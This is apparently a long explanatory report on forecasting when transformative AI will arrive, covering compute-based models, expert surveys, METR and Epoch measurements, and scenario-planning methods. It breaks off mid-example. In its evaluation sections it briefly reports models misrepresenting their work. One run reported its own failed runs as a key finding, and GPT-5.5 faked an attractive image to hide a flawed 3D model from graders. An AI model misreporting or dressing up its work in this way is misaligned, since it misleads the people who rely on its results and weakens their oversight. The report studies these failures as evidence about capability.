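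Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, is based on language models' errors in predicting text rather than on comparisons with the brain. Researchers had found that these errors fall in a regular way as the computation used in training increases. Epoch used this pattern to estimate how much computation would produce a model whose writing a skilled judge could not tell from a person's, even over the length of a scientific paper. That model could presumably do the intellectual work that goes into such a paper. The estimate is meant as an upper limit, because a system might be able to do the work without passing for human. Epoch then added projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, and got a median date of 2033.

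These medians differ by 19 years because the two models use different inputs in both steps. Neither model shows that its first step is right. The brain may be a poor guide to what machines need, and an AI that imitates scientific papers perfectly might still be unable to run an experiment.

Both models estimate when a developer could afford the training run for TAI, so their dates depend on spending as well as technology. Suppose that training TAI with today's methods would take 10^30 operations, that a dollar buys 10^18 operations, and that the largest training budget is $1 billion. The developer can buy 10^27 operations, a thousandth of what is needed. If every two and a half years the price of an operation halves, better algorithms halve the number needed, and the budget doubles, the gap shrinks eightfold each time and closes after about eight years. If investors won't fund more than $1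 billion, the same technical progress closes the gap after about twelve and a half years, so TAI arrives about four years later.

A forecast of this kind is therefore partly a forecast of how much companies will spend. A finished system also comes later than the date when its training run becomes affordable, because someone has to decide to pay for the run, and training and testing then take months.

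The cost of training an AI system does not determine the cost of running it, so a planner whose scenario depends on AI being as cheap as human labour has to check that the forecasting model includes both.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, now publishes the most frequently updated forecasts of this type. Its model also starts from computing power, adjusted for improvements in software. However, its authors have begun to doubt that a single quantity of training computation can still capture how capable a system is, and they use other evidence to decide how much is enough. They forecast a series of milestones, of which these are the most useful for dating TAI:

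- *Automated Coder.* The leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- *Superhuman AI Researcher.* Roughly, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI.* The system is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses this milestone when it charts its forecasts of AGI.

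A company could reach all three milestones without selling anything, so the dates refer to capabilities in the laboratory. The first two milestones resemble what Cotra calls parity, the point at which losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people. They also partly account for cost and reliability, since no company would prefer an AI that was too expensive to run or kept breaking its software. The Superhuman AI Researcher is close to the AI-research threshold for TAI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is nearer to HLMI, but HLMI also covers physical tasks and explicitly requires machines to be cheaper than people.

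Until August 2026 the group set the requirement for an Automated Coder from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. It then added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one, which it prefers, on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at those companies. In the simple version of the uplift method, the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If the uplift today is *u*, an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, and each doubling takes *d* months, the wait is

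*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives a date of about May 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured well. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April, and after one correction their surveys imply a doubling time of about three and a half months. With those numbers, the Automated Coder arrives around the middle of 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower limit for the current uplift, 1.04, comes from a METR study that probably understated it, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. With that figure and a five-month doubling time, the date is the spring of 2030. The employee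 surveys are also weak evidence, because they record what people believe about their own speed, and the earlier one covered only heavy users of the company's coding tool.

The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. This reason is not very strong, because the same few people chose the inputs to all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored answers they already believed. One of them, Brendan Halstead, thought the model's forecast was overconfident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

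AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's forward by a similar amount. The August update changed little. At that point Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. At the start of the year, Kokotajlo had expected an easier milestone in late 2029. The forecast for AI that can take over AI research has therefore moved at least two years earlier in less than a year.

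The immediate cause was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. In August the group had judged that progress was running at 70–90% of the story's pace. That judgement combined many measures, with the speed-up from AI among those furthest behind, while the November comparison covers one measure at one company. The group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though it thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

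Since August, the group has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible and no government slows it down. Before then, some members were already assuming this, but the group's published notes implied the opposite, so its older figures are not perfectly comparable with the new ones. A planner who thinks a serious slowdown is likely should expect the milestones later than the group's dates.

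Other close observers were not persuaded that 2027 is the most likely year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slowed development. This disagreement is small compared with the differences within surveys, where the wording of the question can double the predicted wait.

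In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can complete in real research are much shorter than those it can complete on tests with clear right answers, and that the gap has been growing. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could do with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's tests would suggest. If Naam is right, forecasts based on such tests predict too early a date. But Naam had little or no such data from Anthropic, which has not published it, while METR's estimate was about Anthropic, so the two analyses may partly describe different companies. They also measure different things, because an AI that cannot finish a long project alone might still make the people working on it twice as fast.

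### Who has been right so far

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and assuming that their six-month predictions would take between six and eighteen months would have worked well. Todd also judged his own forecasts from March 2025 too slow.

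The later dates from surveys and panels may be too late, since they come largely from the groups that underestimated progress. But this doesn't justify moving every forecast earlier by the same amount, because some forecasters have already corrected for their mistake, and adjusting their new figures would correct for it twice.

As in the persuasion tournament of 2022, near-term results do not settle the long-range dispute. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the year's developments about as well as people who expected it later. Forecasters can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about how much further AI has to go, or disagree about what high scores imply for society.

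### Combining forecasts

Side by side, the forecasts look far apart, but hardly any two of them concern the same event:

| Source | Event | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model, 2020 | Somebody can afford to train TAI | 2052 |
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach, 2023 | Somebody can afford to train TAI | 2033 |
| Grace and colleagues, survey of 2023 | HLMI is feasible | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey of 2024, reported by Portfolio | HLMI is feasible | 2042 |
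| The same survey | Every occupation could be automated | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI is commercially available | 2050, if this happens before 2100 |
| Kokotajlo in April 2026, from the AI Futures Project | A company has an Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

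A planner has to convert these dates to one definition before combining them, which can take several adjustments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, AGI has to do only non-physical work and may cost up to five times as much as a person, so the definition is looser than HLMI on both counts. But the forecast date is the year in which more than half of the panellists will agree that such a system is on sale, which could be some time after a laboratory builds it.

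The median expert also gave only an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%, and it reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065.

Questions about what a panel will say need particular care, because the share of panellists expected to choose a scenario can be very different from the chance that the scenario happens. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the institute asked what percentage of panellists would pick slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of 2030. It then reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance that rapid progress would happen. If everyone were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23%, but the chance that most of the panel chose it would be zero.

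A forecast is easier to convert when the forecaster dates capability and adoption separately. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a separate 50% chance that it will be doing at least half of them within ten years after that. A planner can use the first number for a laboratory date and both for an economic one. Adding the two medians gives 2044, but this is only a rough guide because the median of a sum need not equal the sum of the medians. The capability date and the adoption delay may also be related. Alexander thinks adoption could be very fast if the AI soon becomes superintelligent at organising it, and whatever brings AGI early might bring that superintelligence early too.

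Even when two forecasts concern the same event, averaging their medians discards most of their information. If one forecaster gives TAI a 50% chance by 2028 and 90% by 2032, and another gives it 5% by 2028, 15% by 2032 and 50% by 2050, the average of their medians is 2039. Averaging the probabilities for each year, as AI Impacts does with its respondents, gives TAI a 27.5% chance by 2028 and 52.5% by 2032. The combined median is seven years earlier than 2039, and the planner can see that 2028 is a serious possibility.

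Averaging forecast dates for different events makes no sense. The midpoint between 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation is 2070, which is not a forecast of either event. One respectable argument for pooling the two sets of answers is that the questions describe the same event in different words, so each set is a flawed measurement of one date. A planner who pools them for that reason can no longer treat the gap between them as evidence about adoption.

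Agreement between forecasters is weaker evidence if they have influenced one another. Sarma and colleagues argue that the signal is stronger because surveys, prediction markets and computing models have all moved towards earlier dates. That would be right if the methods were independent, but survey respondents read about the models, and modellers know what their colleagues think. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months for coding uplift, longer than the employee surveys implied, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Averaging Kokotajlo's forecast with Lifland's therefore counts some of Lifland's judgement twice.

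Correlated errors can make an average much less reliable. If nine forecasters each have a typical error of ten years and their errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of about 3.3 years. If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.5, the average has a typical error of about 7.5 years, and adding more forecasters of the same kind would never bring it below seven.

Forecasters can also change their forecasts at the same time without copying each other, because they have all seen the same new evidence. Zvi describes many people revising their dates after METR's report in November 2026, and complains that they should have done so months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. A planner should treat those revisions as one piece of evidence. If METR has overestimated how much AI is speeding up work at Anthropic, every forecast revised because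 of the report is too early for the same reason.

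## How to tell whether transformative AI has arrived

A forecast date for transformative AI is useful only if someone can recognise its arrival. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, one of the company's leaders said that AGI was here, according to the newsletter Latent Space. A planner whose strategy depended on AGI's arrival would have had to decide whether to act on that remark.

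Karnofsky wrote his detailed definition of transformative AI partly to help people judge for themselves whether anyone had developed it. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* explains why this judgment gets harder as AI improves. The change can be so gradual that people living through it may not be able to say when transformative AI arrived. The concept is most useful beforehand, when people are deciding how to prepare.

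A vague threshold for TAI matters little if people disagree by only a few months about when AI crossed it. Other obstacles could keep people from recognizing TAI for longer than that.

### Why arrival is hard to recognise

AI reaches human level in different abilities at different times, even within one job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's AI agents succeed on their own 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. If a definition requires AI to match people at everything, TAI arrives only when the last ability reaches human level, and by then AI may have been far better than people at the rest for years. A definition that requires only some abilities gives an earlier date, but someone must choose which ones count.

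The first transformative system may also be one that outsiders cannot use. METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed relied partly on unreleased models. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. That person could have been wrong despite reasoning carefully from all the evidence available to them.

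Finally, a test can show a model's best performance without showing how often it fails. If a model answers 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try, the score does not show whether it would get the same questions right on another try.

Suppose a model scores 97% on a test, and the test is then changed so that it must answer each question correctly five times in a row. If the model always fails the same 3% of questions, it will still score 97%. If it instead has a 3% chance of failing any question on any try, it will get all five tries right only 86% of the time. An employer can keep a model away from work it always gets wrong, but if its errors are scattered, somebody has to check everything.

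### The case that AI has crossed a threshold

The most striking evidence comes from mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that anyone could check the counterexample very quickly but would be highly unlikely to find it by brute force.

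The failure rate matters much less in mathematics than in office work, because a mathematician who can check proofs reliably needs only one success, even if the model has failed a hundred times first. Scores on tests of research-level mathematics are also nearly at the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98% on the hardest tier of one such test, FrontierMath.

METR's time horizons support a broader case. The method, which METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced, starts by timing skilled people on a set of tasks. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and the researchers fit a curve to each model's results. One way to write such a curve is

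P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and β controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is *h*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used new, harder tasks and found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation. They estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) in nine or ten months and a working year (2,000 hours) in a little under two years.

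METR's estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing are more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, equivalent to about four months of progress at the current rate. Estimates for individual models can be less certain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites a METR estimate for one model that ranged from 5 to 66 hours, or about a year of progress at that rate.

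The estimate for Anthropic is the best evidence that AI has crossed the AI-research threshold. In findings that Zvi quotes, METR reported that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It found no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress over the next year, although its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it saw more data. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

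Some people doubt that AI caused most of the speed-up. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR was confident that training compute had not been growing faster than before, but said that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

### The case that it has not

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested models on work that its own employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and people graded the output against the standards they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. In October the two leading models averaged 65%.

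The mistakes would worry a manager. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed other models too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style to work from, but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

Newer models were available by November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six it tested met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their scores on Epoch's benchmark index were similar. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which makes them poor judges of when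 a job is finished.

The finding that "no model passed any task" is less decisive than it sounds. Epoch had already removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks as models master them, the finding could stay the same while AI takes over much of the organisation's work. A planner should therefore also count the tasks Epoch has removed.

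Results from other workplaces are similar. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 paid freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 16.1% of projects, up from 2.5% eight months earlier. Another test uses assignments from multi-week office projects, whose relevant facts are scattered across thousands of emails, messages and other files. The best model met every requirement on only 3% of the assignments, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Both results are for Fable 5, which is older than the models in Epoch's tests.

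METR's tasks leave out much of what makes such work difficult. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR had acknowledged in its original study: a computer could score every task automatically, no task involved working with other agents, and very few punished a single mistake. METR's November update added more open-ended work, and the models did worse on it. The models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

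Internal data from AI companies allows a comparison between METR's tasks and real research. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their horizon on this work was probably about two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours. Much of that gap may come from how the two organisations measure human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its task times apply to a new employee or a freelancer, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast.

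That explanation is less convincing when the required success rate is higher. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's tests would give a figure for OpenAI 33 times as long. AI still seems to fail at many short tasks in real work, for reasons that have little to do with their length.

### The verdict in December 2026

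On the published evidence, AI has not met Karnofsky's wages clause. Most full-time jobs in 2016 involved physical work that robots cannot yet do, so AI clearly falls short if the clause counts jobs. It comes closer if the clause counts wages, but AI would have to do the work unaided, and the freelance and office tests suggest it usually cannot. The most expensive model in the office test cost just over $31 per task, so cost is not the main obstacle.

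Karnofsky did not specify how large a "task" is, which leaves some room for argument. If an analyst's week is counted as 200 short tasks, AI may well be able to do most of them, but if it is counted as two reports that a client must accept, AI may be able to do neither. The second reading fits the word "unaided" better, because under the first someone still has to divide up the work and put it back together.

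The science clause covers the whole development of a technology, including choosing a useful one, running experiments and noticing when an experiment has gone wrong. Proving a theorem involves none of these skills. Epoch's and METR's tests found weaknesses in exactly these areas. AI research might be the best candidate for such a technology, but METR's contacts at Anthropic said that AI was speeding up the work mainly by assisting people and less through fully autonomous contributions.

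Other definitions give different verdicts:

| Definition | Verdict | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's wages clause, counting jobs | Not met | Machines can do most farm, factory and shop work for about what people cost |
| The same clause, counting wages | Probably not met | Employers grade AI's work on a sample of 2016 tasks, weighted by pay, without knowing who did it |
| Karnofsky's science clause | Probably not met | AI takes a major technology from the choice of problem to a working product, and people later credit that technology with a transition |
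| Karnofsky's surveillance clause | Open | Historians agree that the technology drove a transition |
| Cotra's 2022 threshold, AI that does most AI research | Open | A company measures how far progress slows without its AI, and how far without its people |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's "transformative", on the scale of electricity | Open | Most areas of life change in ways that people could not reverse |
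| HLMI, or the economists' full automation | Not met | One valuable task that people still do better is enough to rule it out |

The mistakes in Epoch's test show that the definition in the last row has not been met, since a model that designs worse charts than an employee does not beat people at every task. They are weaker evidence about whether Karnofsky's less demanding definition has been met.

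Cotra's threshold is the closest to being met. It requires AI to make AI progress many times faster, but METR's central estimate for Anthropic is a doubling from all causes. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. At parity, as Cotra defines it, losing the AI would hurt more than losing all the people. Researchers may be bad at answering such a question, but the 40% figure suggests that the agents are much more than a minor convenience and still well short of parity.

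An unreleased system could prove these conclusions wrong. METR's investigation makes this less likely for Anthropic as of October, because its staff saw results from internal models and still described AI mostly as an assistant. No comparable investigation covers every other leading company.

### Watching indicators

Planners can act without waiting for agreement that TAI has arrived. For each action in the plan, they can identify the change in AI that would make it urgent, choose an observation that would reveal that change, and write down in advance what result would trigger the action. An employment ministry might expand retraining when AI can complete half of a broad sample of freelance projects. A government worried about runaway AI research would watch the pace of progress inside the leading companies, and might need to act while AI could still complete few of the freelance projects.

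A short list could look like this:

| Indicator | Recent result | Who outside a laboratory could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of freelance projects done to a professional standard | 16.1% | Any group that can pay expert graders |
| Tasks an employer has handed over to AI | One, in part, at Epoch | Any employer, for its own work |
| Length of software task that public models complete half the time | Up to 27 hours | Any group that can use the models and time skilled people on the same tasks |
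| Share of their team that AI researchers would give up to keep AI | 40% at OpenAI | Only people with access to the staff |
| Pace of progress, including unreleased models | About 1.9 times the earlier rate at Anthropic | Only assessors the company admits |

Public research contests could also provide useful evidence. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. METR has sorted the improvements by whether people or AI agents made them. Outsiders can follow such contests without a company's permission, although a small public contest may be a poor guide to research on the largest models.

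Triggers work best when they describe a concrete event. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing scale measures AI capability in equal units, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. A rise from 60% to 70% on a test might therefore be a much smaller step than a rise from 90% to 100%. A trigger such as "an employer stops checking the AI's work" is easier to interpret than either rise.

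Checking also costs money, because AI cannot yet replace the human graders. The Remote Labor Index tried AI judges, which gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high, according to The Decoder. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose actual 3D model was flawed. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice the flaws.

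The indicators closest to the AI-research threshold are the hardest for outsiders to verify. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In return for access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

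METR is more independent than a company's own staff. *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express reports that METR gets most of its money from philanthropists and accepts free computing credits, but no cash, from the major AI companies. It has also been willing to disagree with Anthropic. Its May 2026 review of the company's case about the risks from automated research found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. But METR still needs the company's permission to conduct such reviews.

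Lawmakers could change that. Mother Jones says audit requirements are slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress. OpenAI says governments should require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Published figures would help, but outsiders would also need the right to inspect the underlying data, including data on unreleased models.

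## How the date is used to build scenarios

The simplest scenario exercises vary only the date of TAI, while the most complex combine it with a dozen other parameters. Adding parameters makes the scenarios more realistic but multiplies their number, so there are soon far too many for anyone to read.

### Varying only the date

In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, the economist Korinek considers three cases: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about five. Katzke, in an article for Convergence Analysis, calls this the simplest kind of scenario planning. Three cases are few enough to work through by hand. A finance ministry considering a pension reform, for instance, could ask how many people would still be paying contributions in 2045 in each case.

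A date alone leaves much of a scenario unspecified. Two officials at the ministry could both assume "AGI in about five years" while one pictures a single company with the only such system and the other pictures dozens of firms selling similar ones cheaply. They might then disagree about the reform.

Unlike the other two values, "business as usual" has no date. It has to cover both the view that AGI will arrive in 60 years and the view that it will never arrive.

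A date given as a number of years from now also shifts as time passes, unless it is converted to a calendar year. In February 2024, when Katzke cited these cases, "about five years" meant early 2029. A planner who picks up the same scenario in December 2026 and counts five years again gets late 2031, which delays the deadline by nearly three years for no reason.

### Cutting the date into ranges

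Korinek's dates are single points. Planners usually cover the years between them by dividing the future into ranges and treating all dates within a range alike.

Representing a range of dates by its midpoint can hide the chance that a plan will finish in time. For example, a charity whose eight-year treaty campaign finishes in January 2035 might use three ranges: TAI before 2032, from 2032 to 2036, and after 2036. In the middle range, the treaty comes in time only if TAI arrives in 2035 or 2036. A planner who uses the midpoint, the middle of 2034, will record the campaign as a failure, even though it has a 40% chance of finishing in time if each of the five years is equally likely.

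The charity could avoid the error by putting a boundary at January 2035. Ranges work best when one ends and the next begins at the date a plan stops working, which will seldom be a round number. But that date differs between projects, so six projects with six finishing dates need seven ranges to describe them all correctly. A planner who wants only three ranges has to accept some mistakes.

Ranges also go out of date. A 2022 survey used "under 20 years" as its earliest range, which meant before 2042. Most of today's debate is about dates within that range. It covers a forecast that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027, and half of the probability in the latest AI Impacts survey of researchers.

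### Adding a second parameter

A common method takes two parameters, picks two extreme values for each, and combines them into four scenarios. Katzke shows that planners need not stick to extremes, by combining Korinek's three timelines with Anthropic's three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. The result is a grid of nine scenarios. The percentages below are invented chances of a catastrophe, added to show how the two parameters can interact:

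| Making AI safe is | Business as usual | AGI in about 20 years | AGI in about 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (optimistic) | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2: 1% | Scenario 3: 2% |
| Of medium difficulty (intermediate) | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5: 10% | Scenario 6: 30% |
| Very hard or impossible (pessimistic) | Scenario 7 | Scenario 8: 60% | Scenario 9: 90% |

Katzke points out that scenario 2 is not necessarily better than scenario 3, although a planner who considered each parameter alone might well prefer AI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, and to be easy rather than hard to make safe. If AI is easy to make safe, its arrival may do much more good than harm, and then sooner is better.

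Suppose a planner would accept up to three percentage points of extra risk to have the benefits of AGI, such as new medicines, 15 years sooner. In the invented figures, the earlier date adds one point of risk in the top row, so the planner should prefer it. It adds 20 points in the middle row and 30 in the bottom row, so in those cases the planner should prefer to wait. A planner who first averaged over the three levels of difficulty would compare a 41% risk for the earlier date with a 24% risk for the later one, and would choose to wait even in the top row, where the benefits of the earlier date outweigh the extra risk.

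The conclusion depends on the three-point figure, which people will disagree about. Someone who cares mostly about distant generations might accept almost no extra risk to get medicines that would arrive 15 years later anyway. The grid shows which rows this disagreement affects but cannot settle it.

A grid can also contain fewer distinct futures than cells. If AGI does not arrive during the planning period, the difficulty of making it safe matters much less, so scenarios 1, 4 and 7 may describe almost the same world.

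### One parameter at a time

Katzke puts the usual limit for reasoning through scenarios by hand at about four to six parameters. Four parameters with three values each give 81 combinations, and six give 729.

Hua and Belfield reached this limit in a Verfassungsblog article that asks whether EU competition law will still be enforceable as AI develops. Katzke lists their five parameters. Four have three values each: the input that matters most for progress (algorithms, computing power or data), the speed of development, what AI can do, and how many companies or states are developing it. The fifth has six values and covers whether the developers are companies or states and whether they compete or cooperate. Together these make 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations.

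Hua and Belfield separately examined how each parameter affects the law, except for the last, which already combines two. This requires only 18 assessments, one for each value, rather than one for each of the 486 combinations.

Analysts who consider each parameter separately could miss effects that appear only in combination. Suppose a competition case takes five years. Fast progress might not matter much if ten companies have similar systems, because customers can switch while the case goes on. Slow progress by a single company might not matter much either. Fast progress by a single company could be far worse, because the court might rule too late for any remedy to work. An analyst who looked first at speed and then at the number of companies could judge both problems manageable.

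Hua and Belfield's "speed" measures the time between one benchmark and the next, though it is also easy to mistake for an arrival date. If AI passes three benchmarks at two-year intervals, it could pass the last in 2031 or in 2045, depending on when it passed the first. To estimate when TAI will arrive, a planner needs to know both the speed and how much progress remains.

### Letting an algorithm choose the scenarios

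Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, started with many more combinations and used a computer to reduce them. They chose 14 parameters, including the date, the pace of takeoff, the actor and region in the lead, and the strength of international governance. Four of these have four possible values and ten have three, so the number of combinations is

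4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544.

(That makes 46 values, although the paper counts 47.) Someone who spent one minute on each combination, without sleeping, would need almost 29 years.

The researchers asked experts to score every value separately, once for how likely it was and once for how much it would affect security and stability. They received 79 sets of answers on likelihood and 42 on impact. They then paired values from different parameters, averaged the scores in each pair, and removed pairs that were redundant or inconsistent. A clustering algorithm sorted the remaining 1,120 pairs into four groups with similar scores, and the researchers wrote a scenario for each group:

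| Scenario | Arrival of advanced AI | How it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | After about 2062 | Slowly, with the technology spread among many people |
| Accelerating Change | About 2042 to 2062 | At a moderate pace, as rival blocs and large companies compete |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | About 2042 to 2062 | Unexpectedly, from many AI agents communicating with one another |
| Emergence | Before 2042 | Very fast, in one non-Western country, during an arms race |

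In practice, Kilian and colleagues used "timeline" to mean an arrival date. The survey asked when somebody would develop AI able to do a substantial share of cognitive tasks, and each scenario has a range of arrival years. The term is easy to misunderstand because Katzke quotes a definition in which it means the duration of the transition once AI has reached a certain level, which would make it a measure of takeoff.

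The experts rated the likelihood of each range of dates separately on a scale, so their scores are not probabilities, even though the paper writes some of them as percentages. Arrival within 20 years scored 42%, arrival in 20 to 40 years 66%, and arrival after more than 40 years 43%. These scores add up to 151%, but the probabilities could not add up to more than 100% because only one of the three can happen. The scores show that the experts thought the middle range was the most likely, but not how probable they thought it was.

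Katzke objects that the four scenarios summarise expert opinion, so they can't predict the future better than the experts can. Another problem is that the method averages the likelihoods of two outcomes to score them as a pair. AGI scored 51% and a competitive takeoff 55%, so the pair scored 53%, but this average doesn't measure how likely the two are to happen together. By the same arithmetic, a 50% chance of rain and a 50% chance of dry streets would give the pair a 50% chance, even though the two rarely occur together. The researchers removed pairs whose outcomes contradict each other, but a logically possible pair could still be very unlikely.

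The algorithm grouped pairs with similar scores, so two values could end up in the same scenario mainly because experts found them about equally likely and equally alarming. The four scenarios do run roughly from the least alarming to the most. Emergence is a coherent scenario, since an arms race could well bring AI early. But the set has no scenario in which AI arrives early and slowly, or early and with strong international cooperation, so a planner cannot use it to isolate the effect of an early date.

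### Mapping causes

In *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), Clarke and colleagues mapped 26 parameters, each with its own smaller map, and used arrows to show how the parameters influence one another and, ultimately, the chance of an existential catastrophe. The map covers the possible routes to high-level machine intelligence, how its capabilities might then grow, whether trained systems will develop goals of their own, how much safety research can help, and how people might lose control. A software version accepts probabilities, so people who disagree about one part of the map can enter different numbers and compare the results.

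On such a map, the date is both a result and a cause, and a strategy is a change to one of the parameters. A much smaller example, with invented numbers, shows how a planner could test a restriction on AI chips:

- TAI has a 40% chance of arriving early. Safety methods have a 30% chance of being ready if it does, and a 70% chance if it arrives late.
- The risk of catastrophe is 5% if safety methods are ready and 40% if they are not.
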